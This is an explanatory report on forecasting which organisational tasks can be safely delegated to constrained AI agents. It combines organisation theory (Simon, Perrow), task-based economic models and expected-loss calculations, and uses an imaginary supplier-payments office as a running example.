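# Predicting which organisational tasks can be safely delegated to constrained AI agents

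## What does it mean to delegate a task safely to a constrained agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools to take actions such as editing files, updating databases, sending emails or making payments. Organisations already use agents to write code, answer customers and run office processes, usually within limits. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a database but not change it, or it may need a person's approval before making a payment. Predicting which tasks these agents will do safely draws on organisation theory, the economics of work and the engineering study of risk.

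There is no agreed definition of an agent. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official guidance of Singapore's technology regulator, describes agents as systems that usually plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, to reach a goal that a user has set. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a white paper for OpenAI, treats "agenticness" as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic the better it pursues complex goals in complex environments with little supervision.

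### Tasks, jobs and delegation

A task is a unit of work that turns inputs into an output. For example, matching an invoice to its order takes in documents and produces a decision to pay or query the invoice. A job is the set of tasks that one person holds. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) models occupations this way, as bundles of tasks whose mix shifts when machines take over some of them. A workflow is a chain of tasks, often spread across several people's jobs, that completes a process, such as handling an invoice from receipt to payment. An organisation can delegate one task from a job to an agent and keep the rest, but the remaining tasks may still depend on the delegated one.

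Delegation means having an agent carry out a task while a person or organisation stays responsible for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that whoever delegates hands over authority to act as well as dividing up the work, and so has to settle who answers for the outcome. Shavit and colleagues want at least one human or legal entity to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes.

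A constrained agent is one whose owner has set limits in advance on its task, permissions, spending or freedom to act without approval. IMDA distinguishes two things that such limits can restrict: the agent's action-space, which is the range of actions its tools and permissions allow, and its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself what to do next. An unsupervised agent that can only read log files has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy, while an agent that can write to every system but needs approval at each step has a large action-space and little autonomy. In *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), an agent acts alone inside a "delegation envelope", must ask at its boundary, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The more severe an action's consequences, the more confidence the agent needs before it may go ahead.

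### A supplier-payments office

Consider the office that pays the suppliers of a medium-sized manufacturer. The firm is imaginary but the work is ordinary, and five of its tasks will do for most purposes:

- Matching invoices to orders. Someone compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery receipt, and releases the payment if they agree.
- Changing a supplier's bank details. A supplier writes to say that it has moved banks, and someone has to decide whether the message is genuine before updating the record.
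- Working out tax on unusual foreign invoices. Few of these arrive and no two are quite alike, though written tax rules cover most of them.
- Settling a dispute with an old supplier. The two firms disagree about a late delivery, and a good outcome depends on past favours and on how much each side wants to keep the relationship.
- Redesigning payment approvals after a merger. Two companies have two sets of rules about who may sign for what, and someone has to produce a single set that managers on both sides will follow.

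The sociologist Charles Perrow's classification of work would put these tasks far apart, even though the same office, and often the same person, handles them.

### Can it, may it, and is it safe?

People often conflate three questions about delegating an organisational task to an agent: whether the agent can do the task, whether the organisation will let it, and whether the result is safe.

Most benchmarks measure capability. *AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on the same 24 household, office and technical tasks, including invoice matching. Two models completed 22 of the tasks and three completed none. These scores are useful, but they count a failed invoice match the same as a failed travel booking, however serious the consequences of either. Another test in the study comes closer to measuring safety.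 On twelve tasks that change the state of a system, the researchers made the system return an ambiguous reply to the agent's action. When the action had gone through, agents completed 67 of 180 trials, about as many as without the ambiguity (70 of 180). When it had not, they completed 14 of 180. In 235 of the 310 trials in which the ambiguous reply appeared, the agent neither successfully checked what had happened nor successfully tried again. If a payment had failed, an agent that behaved this way would leave the supplier unpaid.

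What an agent is permitted to do does not depend only on what it can do. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that the longest uninterrupted runs of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Because the rise was smooth across model releases, Anthropic suggested that existing models could handle more autonomy than they were exercising. Official advice is more cautious. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the guidance issued in May 2026 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other US and foreign agencies urges organisations to use agents mainly for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

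Under one company's rules for its own IT help desk, being able to do a task is not enough for an AI agent to be permitted to do it. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation firm, scored each type of request on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests alone, such as password resets. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes and releases of new software. Dayos excludes these because of the risk, and would do so even if the agent usually got them right.

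In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They argue that a 90% success rate can be good enough for an assistant whose work a person reviews, but unacceptable for an agent that runs alone if nobody can predict which 10% of tasks it will fail. In their simulated customer-service tests, the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

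An agent can also be safe without being capable. If it cannot work out the tax on a Brazilian invoice but stops and passes the invoice to a clerk, the office loses only a few minutes.

### Expected harm

A rough measure of safety is the loss to expect over a period, say a year:

$$\text{expected loss} = N \times p \times u \times L$$

Here *N* is the number of actions, *p* the chance that an action contains a harmful error, *u* the chance that nobody catches the error in time, and *L* the average loss from an error not caught in time. The formula is the usual engineering calculation of probability times damage, with the probability split in two to give error detection its own term. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* expresses the product of probability and damage in euros per year. The formula applies equally to a human clerk, and for many decisions the useful figure is the difference between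 the agent's expected loss and the clerk's.

The harm a mistake does can depend on whether someone catches it in time. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant whose user asks it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices only after the refund period has ended. Had the user noticed before then, the mistake would have cost almost nothing. An agent's choice of action can also affect how long a mistake stays reversible. *DelegationBench* (2026) gives the instruction to clean up generated files in a Downloads folder. An agent can move a file to the Trash, where it stays recoverable for 30 days, or delete it permanently. Both carry out the instruction, but only moving the file to the Trash leaves time to correct a mistake.

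*N* and *p* must also count the same thing. Shavit and colleagues warn that rare errors compound over long sequences of actions, so an error rate per step is little use for judging a whole task unless the number of steps is known. If an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and the steps are independent, it will complete twenty steps without an error only about 90% of the time.

When estimating *L*, multiplying the average chance of missing an error by the average size of an error can understate the loss, because large errors may be the ones people miss. In a user study, *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) compared 23 kinds of agent failure and found that people expected the failures they rated most severe to be the hardest to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). These are perceptions, and people may simply assume that what they cannot see is worse. But if real losses follow the same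 pattern, the understatement could be large. In an invented example, four errors in five cost £500 each and are missed 5% of the time, while the fifth costs £8,000 and is missed 80% of the time. The average error costs £2,000 and the average chance of missing one is 20%, which multiply to £400 per error, but multiplying each error's cost by its own chance of being missed and then averaging gives £1,300.

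### The same average, two different risks

Two of the payments office's tasks show what an average leaves out. All the inputs are invented, and the probabilities in the last two rows assume that errors occur independently.

| | Invoice matches | Bank-detail changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a year | 10,000 | 200 |
| Harmful errors, at 0.5% | 50 | 1 |
| Errors that nobody catches, at 20% | 10 | 0.2 |
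| Loss from each | £2,000 | £100,000 |
| Average yearly loss | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Chance of a year with no loss | about 1 in 22,000 | 82% |
| Chance of losing £100,000 or more | negligible | 18% |

Invoice errors will cost the office between £8,000 and £34,000 in about 97 years out of 100, so it can budget for them. Errors with bank details will cost nothing in most years, but £100,000 or more in roughly one year in six. The office can therefore learn very little from a first year without such a loss, because that would still be more likely than not if the agent's error rate were three times as high.

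This is why Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as probability times consequence and preferred "probability and consequence". They defined risk as a list of scenarios, each with its own likelihood and damage, which a single number cannot represent. Rabanser and colleagues do multiply probability by consequence to score an agent's safety, but they keep that score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and catastrophically 1% of the time would still have a good average.

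Invoice matching isn't inherently safe either. The narrow range above depends on the errors being independent, but software tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose instead that once in ten years the agent misreads a rule and applies it wrongly to 500 invoices, and that a fifth of those errors get through. The average loss is still £20,000 a year, but the organisation now loses £200,000 at once.

The bank-details figures concern a fraud in which criminals pose as suppliers and claim that their account details have changed, often after breaking into an email account. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* records 1,217 cases of invoice and mandate fraud against business accounts in 2025. Victims lost £28.0 million and got back £10.6 million. The average loss was about £23,000 before any recovery, so the invented £100,000 suits a firm with unusually large suppliers. Using £23,000 instead would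 lower the average yearly loss to £4,600. Most of these frauds deceived people, so leaving the task to humans also carries a risk of loss. The 0.5% is less reliable than the £100,000 because it depends on how many fraudsters write in and how hard they try, and they will presumably write more often once a trick works. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their measurements.

A cautious organisation will treat the two tasks differently even where their averages agree. In the economic model of *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users who fear that one bad failure will outweigh many small gains delegate only where they have strong evidence of safety. They therefore delegate less than the averages alone would justify, and learn less about the agent as a result. The expected loss per action is also a reason to treat the tasks differently, since it is £2 for an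 invoice match and £100 for a change of bank details. In a simple model, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the agent should take no actions without review once the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it.

The merger task provides almost no data for the formula, since *N* is one and nobody has a record of the agent redesigning approvals at this firm. A flaw in the new rules could also affect every later payment. Kaplan and Garrick distinguish a frequency, which comes from repeated trials, from a probability, which expresses a degree of confidence and can apply to a single event. The office can count its invoice errors, but it can only say how confident it is about the merger. Much of that confidence concerns what Kaplan and Garrick call the "other" category, the scenarios that nobody has thought to list.

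### Three forecasts

Managers most want to know where organisations will use agents safely. Predicting this requires estimating every term in the formula and the worst case. It also requires guessing which tasks organisations will allow agents to do, since an organisation may choose not to delegate a task that an agent could do safely.

Predicting where agents will fail is a narrower problem. It depends mostly on *p*, and it includes failures that only waste time. A forecaster could predict the failures correctly and still be wrong about harm, if the failures turn out to be easy to spot and reverse.

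Which sectors will have serious accidents first depends on how quickly each adopts agents and on rare, large losses that don't show up in averages. A sector that doesn't use agents has an *N* of zero, however dangerous its work, so the first serious accidents may come from less dangerous work that organisations delegate sooner and in larger amounts.

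## How does organisation theory tell routine work from non-routine work?

Long before AI agents existed, organisation theorists classified work by how much of it people could settle in advance. Herbert Simon, an economist who helped found AI research, drew the best-known distinction between routine and non-routine work in *The New Science of Management Decision* (1960). Gorry and Morton (1971) used it in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* to work out which decisions a company could leave to its computers.

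Simon calls a decision programmed to the extent that it is repetitive and someone has worked out a definite procedure for it. He calls it non-programmed to the extent that it is "novel, unstructured and consequential". Most decisions fall somewhere between the two. According to Simon, an organisation might have no set method for a problem because the problem is new, because it is hard to pin down, or because it matters enough to deserve "a custom-tailored treatment". Importance is separate from difficulty, since a firm could write a procedure for an important decision and still prefer to treat each case individually.

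Simon also divided decisions into phases: noticing that something needs deciding, working out the options, and choosing one. Gorry and Morton call a decision fully structured if there are rules for all three. For example, when demand is predictable, a warehouse system can detect that stock has fallen below a set level, calculate the order size and place the order. If only some phases have rules, a machine can handle those and a person can handle the rest. Changing a supplier's bank details is one such decision. The choice is obvious once the office knows whether the request is genuine, so nearly all the difficulty is in noticing a false one.

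In *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*, written in about 1966, Klahr and Leavitt used the same idea to forecast what computers would take over. They argued that a computer program and a group of people organised to do a task are often interchangeable. Payroll was their clearest example because its steps were already specified. Production scheduling was less clear-cut, and a decision to expand a factory was "ill-structured". They observed that computers had replaced people in many routine jobs but had barely affected top managers. They expected programs that make good but fallible guesses to reach the upper levels of management later.

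### Perrow's two dimensions

Simon's scale combines how often a problem is new with how well anyone understands it. Charles Perrow separated the two in "A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations" (1967). He started from an organisation's technology, meaning the actions people perform on a raw material to change it. The material could be steel, a patient or the figures on an invoice. The Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Comparative Analysis of Organizations* summarises Perrow's questions about the work: "are there few or many problems and can they be analyzed?"

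A task's variability is the number of exceptional cases it presents. Its analysability is how far people can work out logically what to do when an exception arises, for instance by consulting a manual or doing a calculation. When they cannot, they rely on experience, intuition or guesswork. Both dimensions are matters of degree, but dividing each in two gives four types of work.

| Type | Exceptions | Search for an answer | Perrow's example | Payments-office task |
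|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Few | Analysable | Mass-produced steel | Matching invoices; changing bank details |
| Engineering | Many | Analysable | Heavy machinery | Tax on unusual foreign invoices |
| Craft | Few | Not analysable | Speciality glass | Dispute with an old supplier |
| Non-routine | Many | Not analysable | Aerospace | Payment approvals after a merger |

Economists use "routine" more broadly, for any work that explicit rules can describe, which would include much of Perrow's engineering type.

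Perrow wanted to know how each type of work shapes an organisation. He compared the supervisors who run production with the technical staff who plan and control it. For each group he asked how much discretion it has, and whether its members coordinate by plan, following rules and schedules, or by feedback, adjusting to one another as they go. In routine work both groups have little discretion and coordinate by plan. In engineering work the technical staff have a lot of discretion and coordinate by feedback, while the supervisors still follow a plan. In craft work it is the supervisors who have the discretion, and the technical staff have little. In non-routine work both have a lot, and each depends heavily on the other. (James Thompson's classification of how tasks depend on each other, also from 1967, is a separate scheme.)

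Perrow designed the framework to compare whole organisations, though he recognised that one organisation could contain several technologies. Later researchers applied it to work units within organisations. Withey, Daft and Cooper (1983), in "Measures of Perrow's Work Unit Technology", developed a questionnaire in which employees report how similar their tasks are from day to day and whether there is a clearly known way to do them. The answers describe the work as employees experience it, and different cases might be exceptional for an agent.

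### Sorting the payments office

Matching invoices is routine work and the easiest of the five tasks to classify. Most invoices agree with their orders, and the clerk has a procedure for the familiar problems with the rest, such as a short delivery or an old price. Working out the tax on unusual foreign invoices is engineering work because the cases differ but written rules cover most of them. If the firm began to import half its parts from Brazil, someone would soon write a checklist for Brazilian tax, and that part of the task would become routine.

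The supplier dispute is craft work because late deliveries are familiar, but nobody could write down how much an old favour should count in the settlement. Redesigning approvals after the merger is non-routine because almost everything about it is new and there is no accepted method.

Changing a supplier's bank details is routine by Perrow's criteria, because the requests look alike and there is a simple procedure of ringing the supplier on a number already on file. But in the previous section's invented figures, an uncaught error costs £100,000, against £2,000 for an invoice match, and Perrow's grid doesn't account for that difference. Simon's definition does, because he counted a decision's importance as a reason to keep it out of a standard procedure. Perrow addressed serious harm in his 1984 theory of accidents, which concerns whole systems rather than single tasks.

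Counting exceptions is also unreliable here because fraudsters try to make false requests look ordinary. An office that missed every fraud would report no exceptions, so its work would seem the most routine of any.

### From types of work to a forecast about agents

Perrow's framework does not cover AI agents, but his account of discretion can be used to predict which work an agent could take over from a person. A constrained agent has little discretion by design. Routine work needs little, so an organisation should be able to delegate all of it. In engineering work, specialists hold the discretion, so the agent could handle the cases its instructions cover and escalate the others.

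In craft work, the people closest to the work have discretion. Someone who knows the old supplier has to decide what to offer, although an agent could collect the delivery records. In non-routine work, there is no stable plan to give the agent. The forecast is therefore that the payments office can fully delegate invoice matching and bank-detail changes, delegate foreign tax with escalation, and leave the dispute and the merger to human judgement.

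### Do agents take over routine work completely?

The forecast ranks tasks better than it predicts how much of each an agent can take over. In *The Delegation Divide*, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026) had two language models read 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and rate how much of each task a current agent could do. The models rated 47.6% of tasks as partly delegable, meaning an agent can carry out substantial steps but a person must still do something essential or review the result. They rated only 2.4% as fully delegable. As Perrow's framework would suggest, clerical jobs such as data entry, typing and proofreading had the largest shares of fully delegable tasks.

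But full delegation was uncommon even in some very routine jobs. The models rated all of a payroll clerk's tasks as at least partly delegable, but only 16% of the work, weighted by importance and frequency, as fully delegable. Klahr and Leavitt thought payroll was the task most obviously suited to a program. Perhaps ordinary software has long handled the arithmetic, leaving clerks with the awkward cases. Limited access is another likely reason. In every group of office jobs, the models marked between 64% and 74% of the work as depending on systems, data or places that an agent would not normally reach. An organisation can grant that access without making the work any more routine.

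These ratings are language models' opinions about agents, so they are weaker evidence than records of agents at work. A group led by one of the researchers rated 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers and chose the same level as the models for 71% of them. The amount of delegable work is less certain than the ranking, because 35% of the world's working time is at least partly delegable by one model's ratings and 51% by the other's.

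The ratings also concern feasibility, which is not enough to show that a task is safe to delegate. Even if an agent handled bank-detail requests as well as a clerk, each mistake could still cost £100,000. Dayos doesn't let its help-desk agent handle security changes for the same reason.

An organisation's losses depend on how many exceptions it mishandles, so the volume of work matters as well as Perrow's variability, which is how often a case is exceptional. Suppose the office handles 10,000 invoices a year, of which 1% are exceptional, and 300 foreign tax cases, of which a third are. Each task then produces 100 exceptions a year. If the agent fails to recognise one in five, it will mishandle 20 invoices and 20 tax cases, even though the invoices are routine work and the tax cases are not.

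### Will agents escalate the right cases?

Delegation with escalation depends on the agent recognising a case that it can't handle. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, agents usually failed to deal with an ambiguous reply, which is discouraging. The tests used only open-weight models and none involved foreign tax, but a tax agent would also need to notice when its usual procedure had stopped working.

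In another respect, the forecast is too cautious, because it assumes that the agent must pass exceptions to a specialist. If the search for an answer is analysable, a language model may be able to find and apply the relevant tax rule itself. It would then need to escalate only the cases that the rules do not settle.

Whether work is routine can depend on who is doing it. Simon (1973) argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* that there is no sharp boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems, and that how structured a problem is depends partly on the power of whoever is solving it. A tax treaty that baffles a clerk may be analysable for a specialist.

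How variable a task is also depends on who or what performs it. *Moving beyond human-centric organizational designs* (Mortimore, 2024) describes how Uber's software assigns trips, sets fares and manages drivers as orders change across a city. A human dispatcher might see many of these changes as exceptions, but they are ordinary cases for software that recalculates every assignment anyway. So an organisation can't reliably place a task on Perrow's grid for an agent by asking its employees how varied and how well understood the task is.

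### Does judgement still have to stay with people?

Mortimore cites research suggesting that people prefer to keep complex, non-routine work, such as strategic planning and building partnerships, and to give AI simpler work, such as a first look at job applications. Because this research is about preferences, it is weak evidence of what an agent could do.

Mortimore thinks that such habits hold organisations back. The paper, an opinion piece in the *Journal of Organization Design*, applies Perrow's broad idea of technology to AI but does not use the four types. Mortimore argues that managers design tasks for a person using a tool, so human limits such as fatigue restrict what the AI can contribute. The paper proposes that AI systems do tasks in their own right, alongside human colleagues. Its examples, Uber, Lyft and two food-delivery firms, show that software can already make decisions that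 a boss once made, including about pay and suspensions. The paper does not test whether this design improves firms' performance.

The forecast that agents could not do craft and non-routine work now looks wrong. In the model ratings that Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño collected, 82% of managers' work and 70% of professionals' work was at least partly delegable, compared with 78% of clerical work. Language models learn from examples of finished work, so a model can write a tactful letter without anyone explaining how. Managers and professionals differed from clerical workers in that very little of their work was fully delegable. The models rated 45% of professionals' work as needing a human to perform it or sign it off for legal or liability reasons, compared with 11% of clerical work. They also rated about half of managers' and professionals' work as depending on in-person trust, care or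 persuasion.

However, the rating scheme could not fully test Perrow's idea because it had no separate category for work that nobody knows how to analyse. Its four barriers to delegation were physical presence, accountability, trust and access.

Slightly older evidence fits Perrow's theory better. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents were efficient and reasonably good at steps that are easy to turn into code, while people were more accurate at steps that are not. But being easy to program is not quite the same as being analysable. The study classes logo design as "half programmable" because code could produce a logo, but designers' tools offer no direct way to do it. Agents also struggled to operate software through its buttons and menus, even though people know how to do that. Some of the failures therefore reflected the limits of 2025 agents and may already be out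 of date.

### Finding an answer and recognising one

Perrow's idea of analysability covers how people find an answer. Whether they can recognise a good answer is a related but separate matter. The two often go together, since a clerk who knows the steps for matching an invoice can also use them to check someone else's match.

A task can be hard to do even when its result is easy to check. Simon's first condition for a well-structured problem is a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution, with a mechanical way to apply it. A proof in formal logic meets that condition because a program can check it, even if finding the proof takes ingenuity. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that one can delegate without having to trust the agent. An architect designing an original house, by contrast, starts with no definite test of a good design,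 and some faults, such as sticking doors, appear only once people are using the building.

Language models have made written procedures less necessary for doing a task, but the organisation still has to specify the result it wants and judge the work. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) compares working with AI to management by delegation, in which a manager sets the goal, the constraints and the required quality and lets the employee choose the method. Specifying and judging the work can take a lot of effort. *Work Agents* (2026) counts specifying, supervising, correcting and integrating an agent's work as part of the total effort of delegating it.

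The dispute with the old supplier shows how hard the judging can be. An agent could write a plausible settlement offer in seconds, but the offer would be hard to take back, and the manufacturer might not find out whether it was a good one until the next time it needed an urgent delivery. Simon described a similar difficulty in chess. Choosing a single move can be treated as a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game cannot, because each move is irrevocable and the opponent's reply changes the problem.

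A program could check part of the merger task. It could confirm that every kind of payment has an approver and that no one can approve their own expenses, but not that managers from both companies will follow the rules. The office might therefore let an agent draft and test the new approval rules, while managers decide whether the result is workable. Perrow's grid would have assigned the whole task to people.

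Phoning the supplier is a definite test of whether emailed bank details are genuine. An agent that can only read emails can't make the call, and reading a fraudulent email more carefully may not help, because a criminal may have sent it from the supplier's real email account. The task is analysable, but this agent lacks the means to do the analysis.

Analysability is thus a poor guide to whether an agent can produce a good answer, but a better one to whether people can specify the task and check the result. This conclusion rests on argument and examples, since none of these studies sorted tasks into Perrow's types and measured how well agents did in each. Some newer schemes treat the relevant traits separately. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) describes 8,000 artificial tasks by seven traits, including ambiguity, ease of verification and risk, and uses them to simulate different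 ways of organising agents. The effect of each trait is an assumption of the simulation, so the scheme is more useful for describing tasks than as evidence of how agents will perform.

### Judgement hidden in routines

Research on organisational routines raises a more basic objection, that work can look routine only because people keep using their judgement to make it so. Feldman and Pentland (2003), in "Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change", define routines as "repetitive, recognizable patterns of interdependent actions, carried out by multiple actors". They distinguish the general idea of a routine from what particular people do on a particular day. A handbook records something like the general idea, but people adapt it to each situation, and an agent with only the handbook would not know about the adaptations.

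In "Office Procedure as Practical Action" (1983), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman analysed how two accounting staff dealt with an overdue invoice when part of the paperwork was missing. They had to work out from the remaining documents what the company had ordered, received and already paid for. The finished file would look as though they had followed the standard procedure. Suchman concluded that the staff had to work to produce an orderly record, and that the procedure described the intended result more than the steps for reaching it.

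A defender of Perrow can reply that his framework never depended on the handbook. If clerks often have to improvise, the task has more exceptions than their manager believes and belongs in a different part of the grid. The improvisation may also follow a pattern. In "Organizational Routines as Grammars of Action" (1994), Pentland and Rueter studied calls to a software company's support line. The calls varied widely, but a fairly simple set of rules could describe how they unfolded, much as a grammar describes many different sentences. An agent could in principle learn such patterns from past cases without anyone writing them down.

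This reply is convincing where the improvisation leaves a record, but often it leaves none. Suppose a clerk knows that one supplier always sends its invoices a day before the goods arrive, and waits a day before matching them. The files will show only perfect matches. Before delegating the task, the office could run the agent on new invoices for a few months without letting it pay anything, and ask the clerks to explain every case in which they acted differently. The office would then learn about the early invoices, because the agent would flag the missing deliveries while the clerks did nothing. But the trial would miss any problem that a clerk had solved by telephone before the invoice arrived.

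## What do economic models of tasks predict?

Unlike organisation theorists, who classify the work itself, economists model how a firm assigns it. In task-based models, the firm gives each task in a job to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. As machines improve or become cheaper, they take over more tasks. Economists built these models to study wages and employment, so the models mainly predict what firms will delegate. Whether delegation is safe depends on mistakes, which many of the models leave out.

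### Tasks that rules can describe

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) sets out the best-known early economic model of tasks. It calls a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. An early example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from instructions on punched cards. Driving through city traffic was non-routine in 2003 because people could do it but nobody could write down all the rules they followed. The paper also separates manual tasks from those that involve information or other people. Combining the two distinctions gives four groups of tasks.

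| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic and interactive | Record-keeping, calculation, repetitive customer service: computers replace workers | Medical diagnosis, legal writing, persuading, managing: computers make workers more productive |
| Manual | Sorting, repetitive assembly: machines replace workers | Cleaning, truck driving: little effect |

What drives change in the model is the falling price of computers. Output *Q* depends on routine labour *L*<sub>R</sub>, computers *C* and non-routine labour *L*<sub>N</sub>:

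$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\,\beta}$$

Here *β* is a number between 0 and 1. Routine labour and computers are added together, so either can replace the other, and a routine worker cannot earn more than the price of the computing power that would do the same work. Non-routine labour multiplies the total, so it becomes more valuable as computing gets cheaper.

American work changed roughly as the model predicts. Autor and his co-authors measured how much each kind of task featured in jobs, and compared later years with the 1960 distribution. By 1998, the average for non-routine analytic work had risen from the 50th percentile of that distribution to the 59th, while routine cognitive work had fallen to the 44th. The shifts were concentrated in industries that computerised quickly.

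Autor and colleagues also cite Simon's remark that controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. A robot that could not cope with a cluttered room may do well on an assembly line. An office can similarly control an agent's environment by making every supplier use the same invoice form.

### The cheaper of two methods

Later models do not fix in advance which kinds of task machines can do. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *The Race Between Man and Machine*, arrange tasks along a line, with those in which people have the greatest advantage at the far end. Two limits determine how far along the line machines get. The technical limit, *I*, is the last task that a machine can do at all. The cost limit, *Ĩ*, is the task for which a machine and a worker cost the same:

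$$\frac{W}{\gamma(\tilde{I})} = R$$

*W* is the wage, *γ*(*i*) is how much of task *i* a worker gets done for that wage, and *R* is the cost of the machine. Firms automate every task up to the lower of the two limits, *I*\* = min{*I*, *Ĩ*}.

Suppose that a clerk costs £20 an hour and an agent costs £2 per task. The agent is cheaper for any task that the clerk completes fewer than ten times an hour. But if the agent can only do tasks that the clerk completes up to six times an hour, its ability limits what the firm delegates, and cutting its price would not lead the firm to delegate more. If the agent could do every task, only its price would limit what the firm delegates.

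Neither limit accounts for mistakes, but a firm can add the expected loss from them to the cost of each method. A clerk who spends 15 minutes on a change of bank details costs £5, and an agent might cost 20p. In the invented figures for the payments office, the agent's expected loss was £100 per change. If the clerk's were £60, delegating the task would save £4.80 on the work but add £40 in expected losses. The comparison should also include the cost of checking the work, which is why the economist Christian Catalini separates tasks by whether people can measure their results.

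### Exposure scores

When language models arrived, economists re-estimated the technical limit by rating tasks for exposure, meaning whether AI could do them or speed them up. In the best-known study, Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, assess tasks in the O\*NET database. The study found that about 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, according to *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (Gao and Huang, 2026).

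Because language models can work without written rules, these scores moved the forecast from routine office work to the non-routine cognitive work that Autor and his co-authors had thought computers could not do. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) compared many such measures and found that better-paid occupations were generally more exposed. The early scores are now mainly of historical interest, because they reflect what people expected of language models in 2023, before agents could carry out long pieces of work.

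A high exposure score may only mean that a person could do the task faster with AI's help. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, exposure measures also leave out the legal, economic and social obstacles that determine the likelihood and speed of adoption. The scores also don't account for harm, so drafting a newsletter and drafting a binding contract could score the same.

The experiments on AI at work do not fill this gap. AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials, but more than 70% of the experimental studies in the review tested simple tasks. The review classes a task as complex if it scores high on at least three of four traits: how much knowledge it requires, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much context it needs. Much organisational work has several of these traits, and scoring each task in isolation leaves out the dependence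 between tasks.

### One failed step

Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of 1993 describes that dependence. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) quotes David Autor's explanation that, in the theory, the whole production process fails if any one step fails. The economist Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the examples of a cook who follows most of a recipe and a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

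Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply the idea to AI by multiplying the quality of the steps:

$$Q = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_n$$

A firm loses more by adding a weak agent when the rest of the process is good. Suppose a process has five steps, each with a quality of 0.99, and these qualities multiply to give a result of 0.95. Replacing one step with an agent of quality 0.90 lowers the result to 0.86, a loss of nearly nine points. If the other four steps had a quality of only 0.80, the same replacement would lower the result by less than four points.

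But delegating one task can also improve how well the others are done. In the model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. If an agent matches the invoices, the clerk has more time to phone suppliers about new bank details. This benefit disappears if the firm then cuts the clerk's hours.

A firm therefore cannot decide about each task separately, because automating one changes the value of automating the next. It may delegate nothing for a while and then several tasks at once, even if agents improve gradually. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure indices that add up tasks overstate how many workers AI will displace. The number displaced depends more on which tasks remain as bottlenecks.

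The O-ring model multiplies the quality of every step, which overstates how much a single failure usually matters in an office, where some steps exist to catch mistakes made in others. For example, a wrong invoice match does no damage if a manager notices it before releasing the payment. The O-ring argument is therefore strongest for work that nobody checks afterwards.

### Steps that agents take over together

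Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. They show that the cheapest arrangement can give AI some steps that people would do better, because this avoids handing work back and forth.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An agent reads suppliers' emails for £1 and updates their records for £1. Between these steps, either the agent or a clerk must decide whether an email is genuine. This decision costs £6 if the agent makes it, including the losses from its mistakes, and £4 if the clerk does. Using the clerk also requires two handovers at £2 each, which brings the total to £10, while the agent can do everything for £8. The firm would then delegate the decision to the agent even though the clerk is better at it.

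The way firms use AI is consistent with the model. Demirer and colleagues found that AI was more likely to carry out a step if it also carried out the neighbouring ones, and that AI did more of the work where exposed steps were close together. A forecaster therefore needs to know where the exposed steps are in a workflow as well as how many there are. This also matters for safety, since firms may give an agent a dangerous step because of the steps before and after it.

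### Modular organisations and cheap errors

Timothy Bresnahan, an economist who studies how firms adopt information technology, doubts that machines replace workers task by task. In *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021), he argues that firms substitute machines for people when they change a whole system of production. He found that the AI already earning large revenues, which matched consumers with products or ran user interfaces, had not replaced workers at the level of tasks.

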